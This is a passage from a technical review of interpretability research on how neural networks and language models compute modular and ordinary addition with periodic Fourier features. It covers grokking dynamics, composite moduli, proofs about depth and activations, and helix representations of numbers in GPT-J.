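When this stage ends, around step 2,200, neurons have begun to favour one frequency but still carry smaller amounts of others. He and colleagues call this a perturbed Fourier solution. The incomplete table causes the perturbation because different frequencies no longer average out exactly over its pairs.

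During the fast clean-up stage, the leading frequency in each neuron keeps growing and the others shrink, while the test loss falls sharply. The total size of the weights is still increasing, which indicates that the loss still drives training along with weight decay.

The clean-up phase starts at about step 10,000, when the training loss is so close to zero that weight decay dominates. The weights shrink, and test accuracy rises slowly towards 100%.

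Weight decay alone could not remove the extra frequencies, because it shrinks all of them in the same proportion. The loss has to rebuild the leading frequency faster than the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives equations for small weights that show how this can happen. Suppose that a neuron's input and output lists all have the same amplitude x at one frequency and their phases are aligned. Then

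dx/dt = Cx² − λx

where λ is the weight decay and C is a positive constant that depends on the activation function and the data. The wave grows if x is larger than λ/C and fades if it is smaller. Weight decay therefore sets a threshold that a frequency must exceed to survive. The equation describes the start of training from small weights, so it is only a rough guide to what happens after a network has memorised its data.

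He and colleagues infer the roles of the loss and weight decay from the order in which their measurements change.

### Memorising neurons and wrong labels

A network can also contain both single-frequency neurons and neurons that never become periodic. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) showed this in *To grok or not to grok* by giving some of the training sums wrong answers. No rule predicts these answers, so a network can only memorise them. Their networks did so and still got all the held-out sums right.

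The networks generalised and memorised with largely different neurons, which the researchers told apart by their inverse participation ratio. The generalising neurons had most of their power at one frequency, while the memorising neurons had theirs spread over many. When the researchers removed the memorising neurons, accuracy fell on the wrongly labelled pairs and rose on the others. Weight decay and dropout pushed all the neurons towards periodic weights. With such regularisation, the networks first learned all the labels and then forgot the wrong ones, so their training accuracy dropped to the share of correctly labelled pairs.

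*Probability-Signature Dynamics* repeats the test at four strengths of weight decay. Its networks use the GELU activation function and train on 80% of the table, with random labels for a tenth of the training pairs.

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled pairs | Randomly labelled pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | Accuracy of 0 |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorised | Nearly all right |
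| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Nearly all right |
| 0.001 | Training fails | Training fails | Training fails |

In a network with weight decay, most neurons shrank towards zero. The few that grew had most of their power at one frequency, and almost all of their growth came from the correctly labelled pairs. This is consistent with the idea of a survival threshold, since many training examples reinforce a wave that fits every correct sum, while a random label supports only its own entry.

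### What is proven about generalising from part of the table

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) compare early and late training. Early on, the weights have moved so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features (the kernel regime). They prove that in this regime a model that treats all residues alike cannot get most held-out sums right unless it trains on at least a constant fraction of the table. The number of examples it needs therefore grows in proportion to p².

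Networks need substantially fewer training examples to generalise once their features can change. The paper proves this for one-hidden-layer networks with the squared activation that fit the training data exactly and whose largest weight stays below a limit. It also proves that gradient descent with a small penalty on the largest weight can find such networks. The guarantee depends on the training loss and the size of the weights. It does not require each neuron to have a single frequency, so it explains the networks' accuracy better than it explains their regular structure.

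*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* proves two theorems about how features change while ReLU networks train. It measures the Fourier fraction, which is the share of the variation in the neurons' output that depends only on a + b. The first theorem holds for any prime p ≥ 101 and uses a specially chosen training set of nearly half the pairs. The network gets every training pair right throughout, while its held-out accuracy rises from 0 to 100% and the Fourier fraction grows by almost 0.1. The second theorem uses a random training set and holds for large primes with probability at least 1 − 2/√p.

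Both theorems start from specially constructed weights, and the paper does not prove that random weights reach such a state. In experiments with random starting weights at p = 31, the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 as held-out accuracy passed 90%. A ReLU neuron with two equal cosine inputs at one frequency has a Fourier fraction of about 0.11, so the final value is what one would expect from single-frequency neurons. But the measure adds up all frequencies, so it doesn't show whether each neuron has only one.

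### Periodic structure without neurons

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking in a method that has no neurons and does not use gradient descent. A kernel machine scores a new input by its similarity to the training examples. The recursive feature machine, which they used, also learns how to measure that similarity:

1. Fit a kernel machine to the training pairs, giving all 2p entries of the one-hot input equal importance.
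2. At each training pair, calculate how the fitted scores would change if each input entry changed slightly.
3. Multiply these sensitivities together in pairs, and average the products over the training data. The result is a matrix that describes which combinations of input entries matter.
4. Use this matrix to measure similarity, fit the kernel machine again, and repeat.

The second step uses gradients, but with respect to the inputs. The fit comes from solving linear equations and matches the training data exactly in every round, so the training loss is always zero. Yet test accuracy goes from near zero to 100% after several rounds. Only the matrix changes during these rounds, so the improvement must come from the features.

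As accuracy rises, the matrix becomes block-circulant, which means that within each block, every row is a shifted copy of the one above. Such a block has a simple effect on waves. If its entries depend only on the difference d between column and row, then applying it to the wave e^(2πika/p) gives

Σ_d m(d) e^(2πik(a + d)/p) = e^(2πika/p) × Σ_d m(d) e^(2πikd/p)

A circulant block multiplies each wave by a constant, so it handles each frequency separately. Mallinar and colleagues also found block-circulant features in neural networks and give theoretical evidence that both kinds of model use them for the same Fourier calculation.

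The shifts come from the task, since raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, and an efficient way of comparing pairs should reflect this. But a circulant matrix can contain every frequency at once, and its form does not single one out. The kernel result shows that periodic structure does not require a neural network, but it does not explain why a neuron would keep only one frequency.

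### Which conditions each case removes

| Case | Neurons | Weight decay | Training data | What forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memana | 1 | None | Full table | Equal power at every frequency |
| He and colleagues, after memorisation | 512 | 2.0 | 75% of the table | A leading frequency mixed with others, which later fade |
| *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, without weight decay | Many | None | 80% of the table, a tenth with random labels | Memorisation of all training pairs |
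| Mallinar and colleagues | None | Not applicable | Part of the table | A circulant matrix that can hold many frequencies |

Training on part of the table delays single-frequency neurons but does not prevent them. Memana's case has a narrow network and no weight decay, although adding weight decay would not revive his dead neuron. The role of weight decay in wide networks is less clear. Gromov's networks with the squared activation learned periodic weights from part of the table without it, while the GELU network with random labels got none of the held-out sums right. These networks differ in both activation function and labels, so comparing them does not show when weight decay is necessary.

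## Deeper networks, learned embeddings and composite moduli

The margin theorem requires all 56 frequencies at p = 113, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which the theorem does not cover, used only five. This raises the questions of why a network uses a few frequencies instead of all of them and how it can add correctly with so few.

### What reduces the number of frequencies

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* traces the difference to learned embeddings and extra layers. The researchers trained networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on 90% of the addition table, for every modulus n from 59 to 66. Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer learned all the frequencies (n/2, rounded down). Networks with two, three or four hidden layers learned far fewer, as did networks with a learned embedding before a single hidden layer. None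 of these networks had attention, so the effect does not require it.

The size of the embedding does not explain it either. Each frequency needs two dimensions, one each for its cosine and sine, so all 56 frequencies at p = 113 would fit into 112 of the 128 dimensions in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

The number of frequencies also grows slowly with the modulus. The researchers trained transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013, and networks without attention with moduli from 3 to 4,999. A logarithmic curve closely fitted the number of frequencies in both cases. But they changed other settings along with the modulus. For the networks without attention, they lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the weight decay from 0.005 to 0.0000005, so the curve does not isolate the effect of the modulus.

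The researchers say they do not know why the number drops. One untested possibility is that weight decay discourages new frequencies, because each one needs two more embedding dimensions, while extra neurons at an existing frequency can reuse the dimensions already there.

### Why a few frequencies are enough

Suppose that a network gives all its frequencies equal strength and that the unwanted terms cancel. The score of candidate c is then the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the network's frequencies k. For p = 113, this gives:

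| Frequencies | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Margin per wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 0.48 |
| All 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 1.01 |

The second row uses the five frequencies from Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Going from one frequency to these five raises the margin per wave about 300-fold, while adding the other 51 only doubles it.

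*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* generalises this by calculating how many randomly drawn frequencies, m, are needed for the right answer to lead every wrong one by more than δm, where δ is a chosen fraction between 0 and 1.

1. Take a wrong candidate that is z steps from the right answer. For each frequency f, let t be the signed distance from fz/n to the nearest whole number. The candidate loses 1 − cos(2πt) at that frequency, which is close to 2π²t² when t is small.
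2. The candidate's total loss is therefore about 2π² times the sum of the m values of t². It is below δm only if the point (t₁, …, tₘ) lies inside a ball of radius √(δm/2π²).
3. For random frequencies, this point is spread roughly evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. The probability that it falls inside the ball is about the ball's volume, which is roughly (eδ/π)^(m/2).
4. Candidates z steps above and z steps below the right answer have the same loss, so there are about n/2 cases. The probability that any of them fails is at most about (n/2)(eδ/π)^(m/2).

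Each extra frequency multiplies this probability by a fixed number below 1, while the modulus affects it only through the factor n/2. The number of frequencies needed therefore grows like log n. If δ is about 0.156 and a success probability of one half is acceptable, the condition becomes m > ln n. For n = 113, ln n is about 4.7, which is close to the five frequencies in the transformer and far below the 56 available.

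The close match depends on the choice of constants. For the same modulus, other choices give quite different numbers:

| Required lead, as a fraction of m | Probability of success | Frequencies needed at n = 113 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | 50% | 4.7 |
| 0.156 | 99% | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 11.3 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 20.6 |

The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear which values best describe a trained network. They state the result as a theorem, but their appendix calls the calculation a heuristic because the approximation in the first step is poor for large t. The logarithmic scaling does not depend on that approximation, since Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, also gives a number of frequencies proportional to ln n. For n = 113, the inequality guarantees a lead of 0.156m with probability one half once there are 14 frequencies.

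The calculation assumes that every neuron has a single frequency, and does not explain why neurons specialise in this way. It explains how many frequencies suffice, but not why training produces only a few when more would widen the margin. It also gives no useful bound on how many neurons each frequency needs.

The frequencies that a trained network learns are also not independent of each other. At modulus 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4. The researchers' explanation is that waves with frequencies related in this way tend to raise the scores of the same wrong answers.

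### Composite moduli

When the modulus is composite, some waves cannot tell all the residues apart. If the frequency f and the modulus n have the greatest common divisor g, the wave cos(2πfa/n) repeats every n/g residues. It therefore depends only on the remainder of a on division by n/g. For n = 12, there are six frequencies:

| Frequency | Greatest common divisor with 12 | The wave depends on | Residues with the same value as 0 |
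|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 1 | a modulo 12 | 0 only |
| 2 | 2 | a modulo 6 | 0, 6 |
| 3 | 3 | a modulo 4 | 0, 4, 8 |
| 4 | 4 | a modulo 3 | 0, 3, 6, 9 |
| 6 | 6 | a modulo 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |

Mathematicians call a set such as {0, 3, 6, 9}, or a shifted copy such as {2, 5, 8, 11}, a coset.

Two incomplete waves can together identify the answer. For example, 7 + 10 is 17, or 5 modulo 12. Frequency 4 depends on the sum modulo 3, which is 2, leaving the candidates 2, 5, 8 and 11. Frequency 3 depends on the sum modulo 4, which is 1, leaving 1, 5 and 9, so only 5 fits both. This is an example of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders modulo 3 and 4 determine a number modulo 12, because 3 and 4 have no common factor.

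Adding the two cosines also singles out the right answer, 5, which scores 2, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, 2 and 8, score 1. Frequencies 2 and 4 could not do this, because both give 5 and 11 the same score. In general, a set of frequencies can identify every answer only if no whole number greater than 1 divides all of them and the modulus.

But a network does not need frequencies that share a factor with n. For n = 12, frequencies 1 and 5 separate the right answer from the wrong ones exactly as well as the pair that follows the Chinese remainder theorem. The right answer still scores 2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, now 3 and 7, still score 1.

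### Approximate cosets

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both pairs in the same terms. Consider where each wave is positive when n = 12. The wave of frequency 4 is positive only on the coset {0, 3, 6, 9}, where it equals 1. The wave of frequency 5 is positive at 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10, which looks irregular until one orders these residues in steps of 5:

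| Residue | 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the wave | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The researchers call such a run of residues an approximate coset. The step is 5 because 5 × 5 = 25 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12, so each step of 5 residues moves one place along the wave. For a general frequency f, the step is the number whose product with f/g leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n/g. Renumbering the residues by this step converts any such wave into one with a single full turn, which makes neurons with different frequencies easy to compare.

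In the algorithm called the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, each frequency gives higher scores to the candidates in an approximate coset that contains the right answer. The candidate near the centre of all these cosets gets the highest total score. This also works for a prime modulus, even though a prime cannot be split into smaller factors.

One proof shows that single-frequency ReLU neurons in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets, and that neurons in later layers respond to combinations of these. It is short because any wave is positive near its peaks, and the residues near a peak form an approximate coset by definition. The result gives a useful common description of single-frequency neurons, but it does not establish whether networks learn them.

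The experiments with composite moduli gave mixed results. Among 5,000 networks trained at modulus 66 (2 × 3 × 11), every architecture favoured frequencies with exact cosets. Frequencies 22 and 33, which depend only on the sum modulo 3 and modulo 2 respectively, also needed markedly fewer neurons than others. At modulus 91 (7 × 13), networks without attention, trained from 100,000 random starts, learned all frequencies about equally often, as they did at the prime modulus 89. The researchers had expected networks to follow the exact Chinese remainder theorem, but gave up this idea partly because of the result at 91.

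The researchers estimate that about a quarter of their runs also produced neurons with mixed frequencies, but they describe their counting method as approximate. In one network at modulus 91, these neurons combined the frequencies 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42, all multiples of 7. Removing a whole group of four such neurons barely changed the accuracy.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves a training result for one-hidden-layer networks that holds for all finite groups, so it covers addition with a composite modulus. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026) study networks that add lists of residues entry by entry modulo a prime. They report that deep networks solve this task with a multidimensional version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

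### Embeddings and later layers

Zhong and colleagues did not explain why many accurate transformers had embeddings that were not circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* attributes this to the choice of plotting axes, which are two of the embedding's main directions. If both directions carry the same frequency, the residues form a circle. If they carry different frequencies, such as 35 and 8, the residues form a looping curve, even though each direction is a clean wave.

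To find out what later layers compute, the researchers fitted waves to the inputs of every neuron, replaced the neurons with the fits, and measured accuracy again. They did this for networks with one to four layers and for many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with ten random starts each. A combination passed only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy.

In networks without attention, sums of waves in a and waves in b fit the neurons in every layer well enough for most combinations to pass. In transformers, these sums were sufficient only in the first layer. From the second layer on, many neurons also contained waves in a + b, which the network would otherwise form only in its final scores, so the fits had to include them.

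Deeper networks used fewer frequencies than shallow ones but had lower losses and wider margins. Some neurons in later layers repeated the first layer's calculation, which the researchers suggest corrects errors. They conjecture that each extra layer makes the probability of wrong answers fall faster as the modulus grows, but do not prove it.

### Whether the Clock and the Pizza differ in kind

The Clock multiplies the two circular coordinates to add their angles, while the Pizza averages them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that networks with ordinary attention and networks with fixed attention in fact learn the same method. The argument concerns the inputs to the first layer of neurons, before ReLU. For a neuron of one frequency with the same phase φ for both numbers, and with ω = 2πk/n, this input is

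cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = (cos ωa + cos ωb) cos φ − (sin ωa + sin ωb) sin φ

The inputs to such neurons depend only on the two sums in brackets, however many neurons there are. These sums are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs (a, b) they fill a disc. If the two phases vary independently from neuron to neuron, the inputs depend instead on the four numbers cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb, which together describe a torus.

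The distinction affects accuracy because the disc, like the Pizza, gives a weak signal when the two residues are nearly opposite, while the torus allows an equally strong signal for every pair, as in Gromov's network with independent phases. The Clock's circle of summed angles cannot arise in either case.

The researchers examined the Pizza and Clock networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation for the neurons of one frequency, as expected for a disc. A network without attention that added the two embeddings gave the same result. Only a network that kept the embeddings side by side had a torus, with about 25% of the variation in each of four directions.

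They then trained hundreds of networks at modulus 59 and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. In both types of transformer, these pairs clustered around a = b, a sign of equal phases. They compared the distributions of pairs using a distance measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The distance was roughly 0.02 to 0.03 between the two types of transformer, and 0.17 to 0.29 between the network with a torus and each of the other types.

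The distance between the transformers is small but still statistically significant. When the researchers recalculated gradient symmetricity, one of the two measures used by Zhong and colleagues, the distance was 0.78, which counts as very strong on the researchers' scale. Values for individual networks still overlapped, so the measure could not always distinguish the types of attention. In the transformers with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons also carried a wave in a + b, so attention had already done part of the multiplication.

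The results therefore support a common geometry in the first layer, though the two types of transformer are not identical, because ordinary attention adds a weak product of its own. The results do not support Zhong and colleagues' view that there are two separate methods.

### Theorems about several layers

Most proofs about modular addition concern a single hidden layer, including the margin theorem and much of the recent work that also covers deeper networks. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that combine a sequence of k group elements, such as k residues to be added. It proves that one-hidden-layer networks starting from vanishingly small weights learn one irreducible representation at a time (for modular addition, one frequency). The order depends on how strongly the input encoding contains each frequency. One-hot inputs contain all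 frequencies equally, so they favour none of them.

These one-hidden-layer networks need a width that grows exponentially with k to learn the task perfectly. Li and colleagues had shown only that an exponential width was enough for their margin theorem. Depth removes the need for exponential width. A recurrent network can add the elements one after another in k steps, and a multilayer network can add neighbouring pairs in parallel, which takes about log k layers. For example, eight residues become four sums, then two, then one.

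Marchetti and colleagues construct the weights of these deeper networks by hand. This shows that depth can greatly reduce the resources the task needs, but not that training produces such weights. The evidence that trained networks have Fourier features in deeper layers is still experimental, such as the second-layer neuron in *Assign and Add*.

### Theorems about other activation functions

A sine activation makes the task much easier. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that a network with two sine neurons can add any number of residues. Let S be the ordinary sum of the inputs. One neuron computes sin(2πS/p). The other has a bias of π/2, so it computes cos(2πS/p). Output weights of sin(2πc/p) and cos(2πc/p) give candidate c the score cos(2π(S − c)/p), which is highest when c is the right answer. Without a bias, the second neuron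 can instead add π/(2m) to its weight for each of the m inputs, but this works only for that value of m.

Huang and Li prove that a ReLU network without biases needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons to add m residues modulo p, so the required width grows with m. Adding 1,000 residues modulo 97 takes at least ten neurons. For two residues the bound is negative, so it doesn't constrain networks trained on the ordinary addition table.

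Such a ReLU network also cannot compute the sum correctly for two input lengths that leave different remainders modulo p. If every input is 1, changing the length from m₁ to m₂ multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, so the network gives the same answer even though the sum modulo p has changed. In Huang and Li's experiments, sine networks trained on up to 19 numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate on much longer sequences, in tests of up to 811 numbers, while ReLU networks fell to chance accuracy.

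Huang and Li also prove a generalisation guarantee for smooth activations, including SiLU and QuickGELU, a close approximation of GELU. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a network with d neurons that fits about d × p training examples will generalise to held-out sums. With 256 neurons and p = 97, this is 24,832 examples, more than the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, so the guarantee is informative only for narrow networks or sums of more than two numbers. It does not show which frequencies training selects.

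*Probability-Signature Dynamics* comes closer to explaining GELU. Its analysis applies to activation functions that are smooth near 0, equal 0 there and have a positive second derivative. For small x, GELU(x) is about 0.5x + 0.4x². For any fixed a, the full table contains every answer equally often, so the linear part has no effect at leading order. That leaves the quadratic part, so the network starts out much like one with the squared activation.

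For a fixed a, the table pairs each b with the answer b + a, which is a shift by a. As in the circulant matrices that Mallinar and colleagues found, shifts keep the frequencies separate. For every nonzero frequency, a neuron's Fourier coefficients approximately follow

dû/dt = C ŵ v̂* − λû
dv̂/dt = C ŵ û* − λv̂
dŵ/dt = C û v̂ − λŵ

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. If the three coefficients have equal size and aligned phases, the equations reduce to the form given earlier, dx/dt = Cx² − λx. Growth speeds up as a wave gets larger. The frequency with the best combination of starting sizes and phases pulls ahead, and its phases align. Training on a random part of the table adds an error that averages to zero, and giving a share α of the training pairs random labels reduces the growth rate by the factor 1 − α.

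Like the earlier equation, these are accurate only while the weights are small, but the result about the winning frequency relies on them until a coefficient grows towards infinity. The result explains why one frequency takes the lead in a GELU neuron, but it does not prove that the neuron ends training with only that frequency. The derivation also excludes tanh, whose second derivative is zero at 0, and softplus, which is nonzero at 0. Memana's single-neuron question also remains open for softplus.

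A limited search of papers up to October 2026 found no theorem that describes a GELU network's training through to the end, and none showing that training produces single-frequency neurons in networks with attention or several hidden layers. For transformers, even the comparison between activation functions is experimental. Huang and Li trained one-layer transformers with sine, ReLU and GELU activations, and those with sine needed substantially fewer examples to reach high accuracy on held-out sums.

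## Periodic number features in language models

Unlike the networks described so far, language models learn from general text, receive numbers as pieces of text called tokens, and mostly do ordinary addition, in which sums don't wrap round, so the theorems about modular addition do not cover them. Waves still appear in their internal states, and researchers have altered those waves to find out whether the models use them.

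When there is no modulus, a wave is easier to describe by its period T, the distance after which it repeats. A wave of frequency k at modulus p has period p/k. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, frequency 14 at modulus 113 had a period of about 8.1. That period had no special meaning, and other random initializations produced other periods. The same few periods, chiefly 2, 5 and 10, recur across language models, which suggests that they come from decimal notation.

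### Fast and slow waves in GPT-2

Zhou, Fu and colleagues gave the first detailed account in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They took GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained on general text, and trained it further to add two numbers of up to 260, with questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." It then answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly. Each number up to 520 is a single token in GPT-2, so the model produces the whole answer in one step.

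The researchers followed the calculation by applying the model's output weights to its internal state after each layer. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

They then applied the same technique to the output of each attention layer and each feed-forward layer (the layers of neurons that alternate with attention). This gives a score for every possible answer, and the Fourier transform of the scores shows which waves the layer contributes. For 15 + 93, feed-forward layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers. Across all test questions, the strongest fast waves in the last 15 layers had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The feed-forward layers also contributed strong slow waves, which give higher scores to numbers of about the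 right size.

The four fast periods, 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, describe the last digit. Any function of the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it is a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. As in modular addition, several waves separate the digits better than one. With period 10 alone, the right digit scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.81. With equal waves at all four fast periods, the right digit scores 4 and the best wrong digits still score only 0.81. But these waves give 98, 108 and 118 the same score, so distinguishing them requires the slow waves.

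### Removing the waves

Zhou and colleagues tested this division of work by deleting either the slow or the fast waves from the layers' outputs. They counted a wave as fast if its period was about 10 or less.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The figures are accuracies on held-out questions, on which the unaltered model scored 99.7%. With the low-frequency Fourier components removed from its feed-forward layers, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. With the high-frequency components removed from attention, its answers were approximately right, with errors of less than 6.

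The researchers conclude that the feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly works out its last digit. Removing fast waves from the feed-forward layers alone lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points, but removing them from both kinds of layer lowers it far more than removing them from attention alone. The feed-forward layers must therefore also carry some information about the last digit, but the model can do without it as long as attention supplies the same information.

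### What pretraining contributes

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the same addition questions from random weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy, its wrong answers were often off by one, and the fast waves did not appear. The pretrained model already has waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. Several other pretrained models have similar waves in their embeddings.

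A more direct test used a smaller model, GPT-2-small. Trained from scratch, it got 54% of the held-out sums right. With pretrained embeddings that were kept fixed and all other weights started at random, it got 100% right in each of five runs. The pretrained embeddings were therefore enough to fix the model's errors, but this doesn't show that their periodic features alone were responsible, because the embeddings also contain other information about numbers, including their size. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained on addition from scratch can also develop periodic features, depending on the tokeniser.

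The evidence for larger models is less direct. GPT-J and Phi-2, which had no extra training on addition but saw four worked examples in the prompt, had similar fast waves in their last 15 layers. The internal states of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 are not public, so the evidence for these models comes only from their answers. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. A model that uses waves for the last digit would make such errors, but so would one that adds column by column and sometimes makes a mistake in the tens column.

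### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a formula that describes how a model represents a number. They studied three language models without training them further. On the 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

The researchers ran GPT-J, the paper's main model, on the integers from 0 to 360, each a single token in that model. The Fourier transform of its internal states after the first layer had sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Along one direction, the states also changed almost linearly with the number from 0 to 99, then jumped at 100. GPT-J therefore seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, and the researchers fitted their formula only to numbers from 0 to 99.

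A circle plus a steady drift in one direction makes a helix, the shape of a spring. The formula combines one line with four circles, of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. It approximates the internal state for the number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Linear regression finds a separate direction in the model's internal state for each of the nine functions, which are a linear function and a sine and cosine for each of four circles. One of the sines, sin(2πa/2), contributes nothing because it is 0 for every whole number a. The linear function is necessary because sums run up to 198, and numbers such as 14 and 114 have the same position on all four circles.

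The period of 100 has weaker support than the other three. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose it partly because slow waves were strong in the data and partly because our number system is decimal. A wave of period 100 completes only one cycle between 0 and 99, so the fit cannot distinguish it from a smooth curve that never repeats.

### Patching in the fitted helix

To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers turned to patching, which means replacing part of a model's internal state during a calculation:

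1. Run the model on a sum a + b and record its internal state at the token for a.
2. Run it on a different sum, a′ + b, but replace the state at the token for a′ with the state that the helix formula gives for a.
3. Measure how much the score of the original answer, a + b, rises.

They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of sums, using only sums the model normally gets right. They compared the result with those for the full recorded state, its nine main directions of variation, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial of degree nine. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise with the full state. For *a* modulo 2, even the full state raised the score by only 0.98, compared with 8.34 for addition, so the percentages in that row describe small effects.

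| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the full state, more than the nine directions that together capture the most variation. The polynomial recovers only 37%, so the periodic part matters. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no effect, so not just any formula with nine terms would work. Deleting the helix harms addition about as much as deleting the whole state.

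The helix does less well on division, multiplication and the equation, where the nine main directions outperform it. For division it is no better than the polynomial. GPT-J's representation of numbers must therefore contain something that these tasks use and the helix does not capture.

### Is it the Clock?

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning the helices, as in the Clock algorithm of small transformers. In GPT-J, they trace four steps:

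1. The tokens for a and b each carry their own helix.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token of the prompt.
3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. Feed-forward layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into scores for the possible answers.

Patching supports the order of these steps. At some layers, a helix in a + b recovered more of the effect at the last token than the 27 main directions of variation did. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads accounted for about 84% of the heads' total effect. Eleven of these mainly copied the helices for a and b, five passed the helix for a + b to the output, and four did both.

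In this account the feed-forward layers do most of the calculation, whereas Zhou and colleagues attributed the calculation of the last digit mainly to attention. Part of the difference may come from heads like the last five, which output waves that earlier feed-forward layers computed. The two studies also examined different models, and only GPT-2-XL had extra training on addition.

The third step, which would make the method a Clock, remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J multiplies the waves in a and b, as the Clock does, but could not find the multiplication in the model. Waves in a + b alone do not identify a Clock, because the Pizza and the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues found also produce them. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

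The researchers then kept only the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effect, about 1% of the total, and fixed the others at their average values. GPT-J still got 80% of the sums right. Next, they fitted each neuron's input with straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, using all four periods for the waves. Replacing the real inputs with these fits preserved about 75% of the performance. This shows that the neurons use periodic information, but because each fit can include up to twelve waves, it doesn't show that each neuron uses a single period.

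### Digits or waves

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe number representations in terms of digits, starting from the errors of Llama 3 8B. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers were wrong in only one digit, often not the last one.

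They then trained probes, which are simple functions that extract a piece of information from a model's internal state. Each probe predicted one digit d as a point on a circle, (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)). On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. For digits in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%, though somewhat higher in base 5. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

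For the last digit, this is the same as finding a wave of period 10. The numbers 5, 15 and 375 all end in 5, and a wave of period 10 has the same value at all of them. The relative success of base 5 also fits, since a circle that represents the last digit in base 5 has period 5.

High probe accuracy on the tens digit does not show whether a model stores the digit itself or a smooth wave of period 100. When the tens digit is represented as an angle on a circle, the angle stays fixed for ten numbers and then jumps by 36 degrees, while the smooth wave turns by 3.6 degrees with every number. Yet about 97% of the Fourier power of the tens digit's circle is in the wave of period 100, and a probe that could read only that wave could still get every tens digit right. If the wave is turned back by 16.2 degrees, it is never more than 16.2 degrees from the correct digit, and rounding goes wrong only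 beyond 18 degrees. Noise would reveal the difference, because the smooth wave comes within 1.8 degrees of the rounding limit for numbers that end in 0 or 9.

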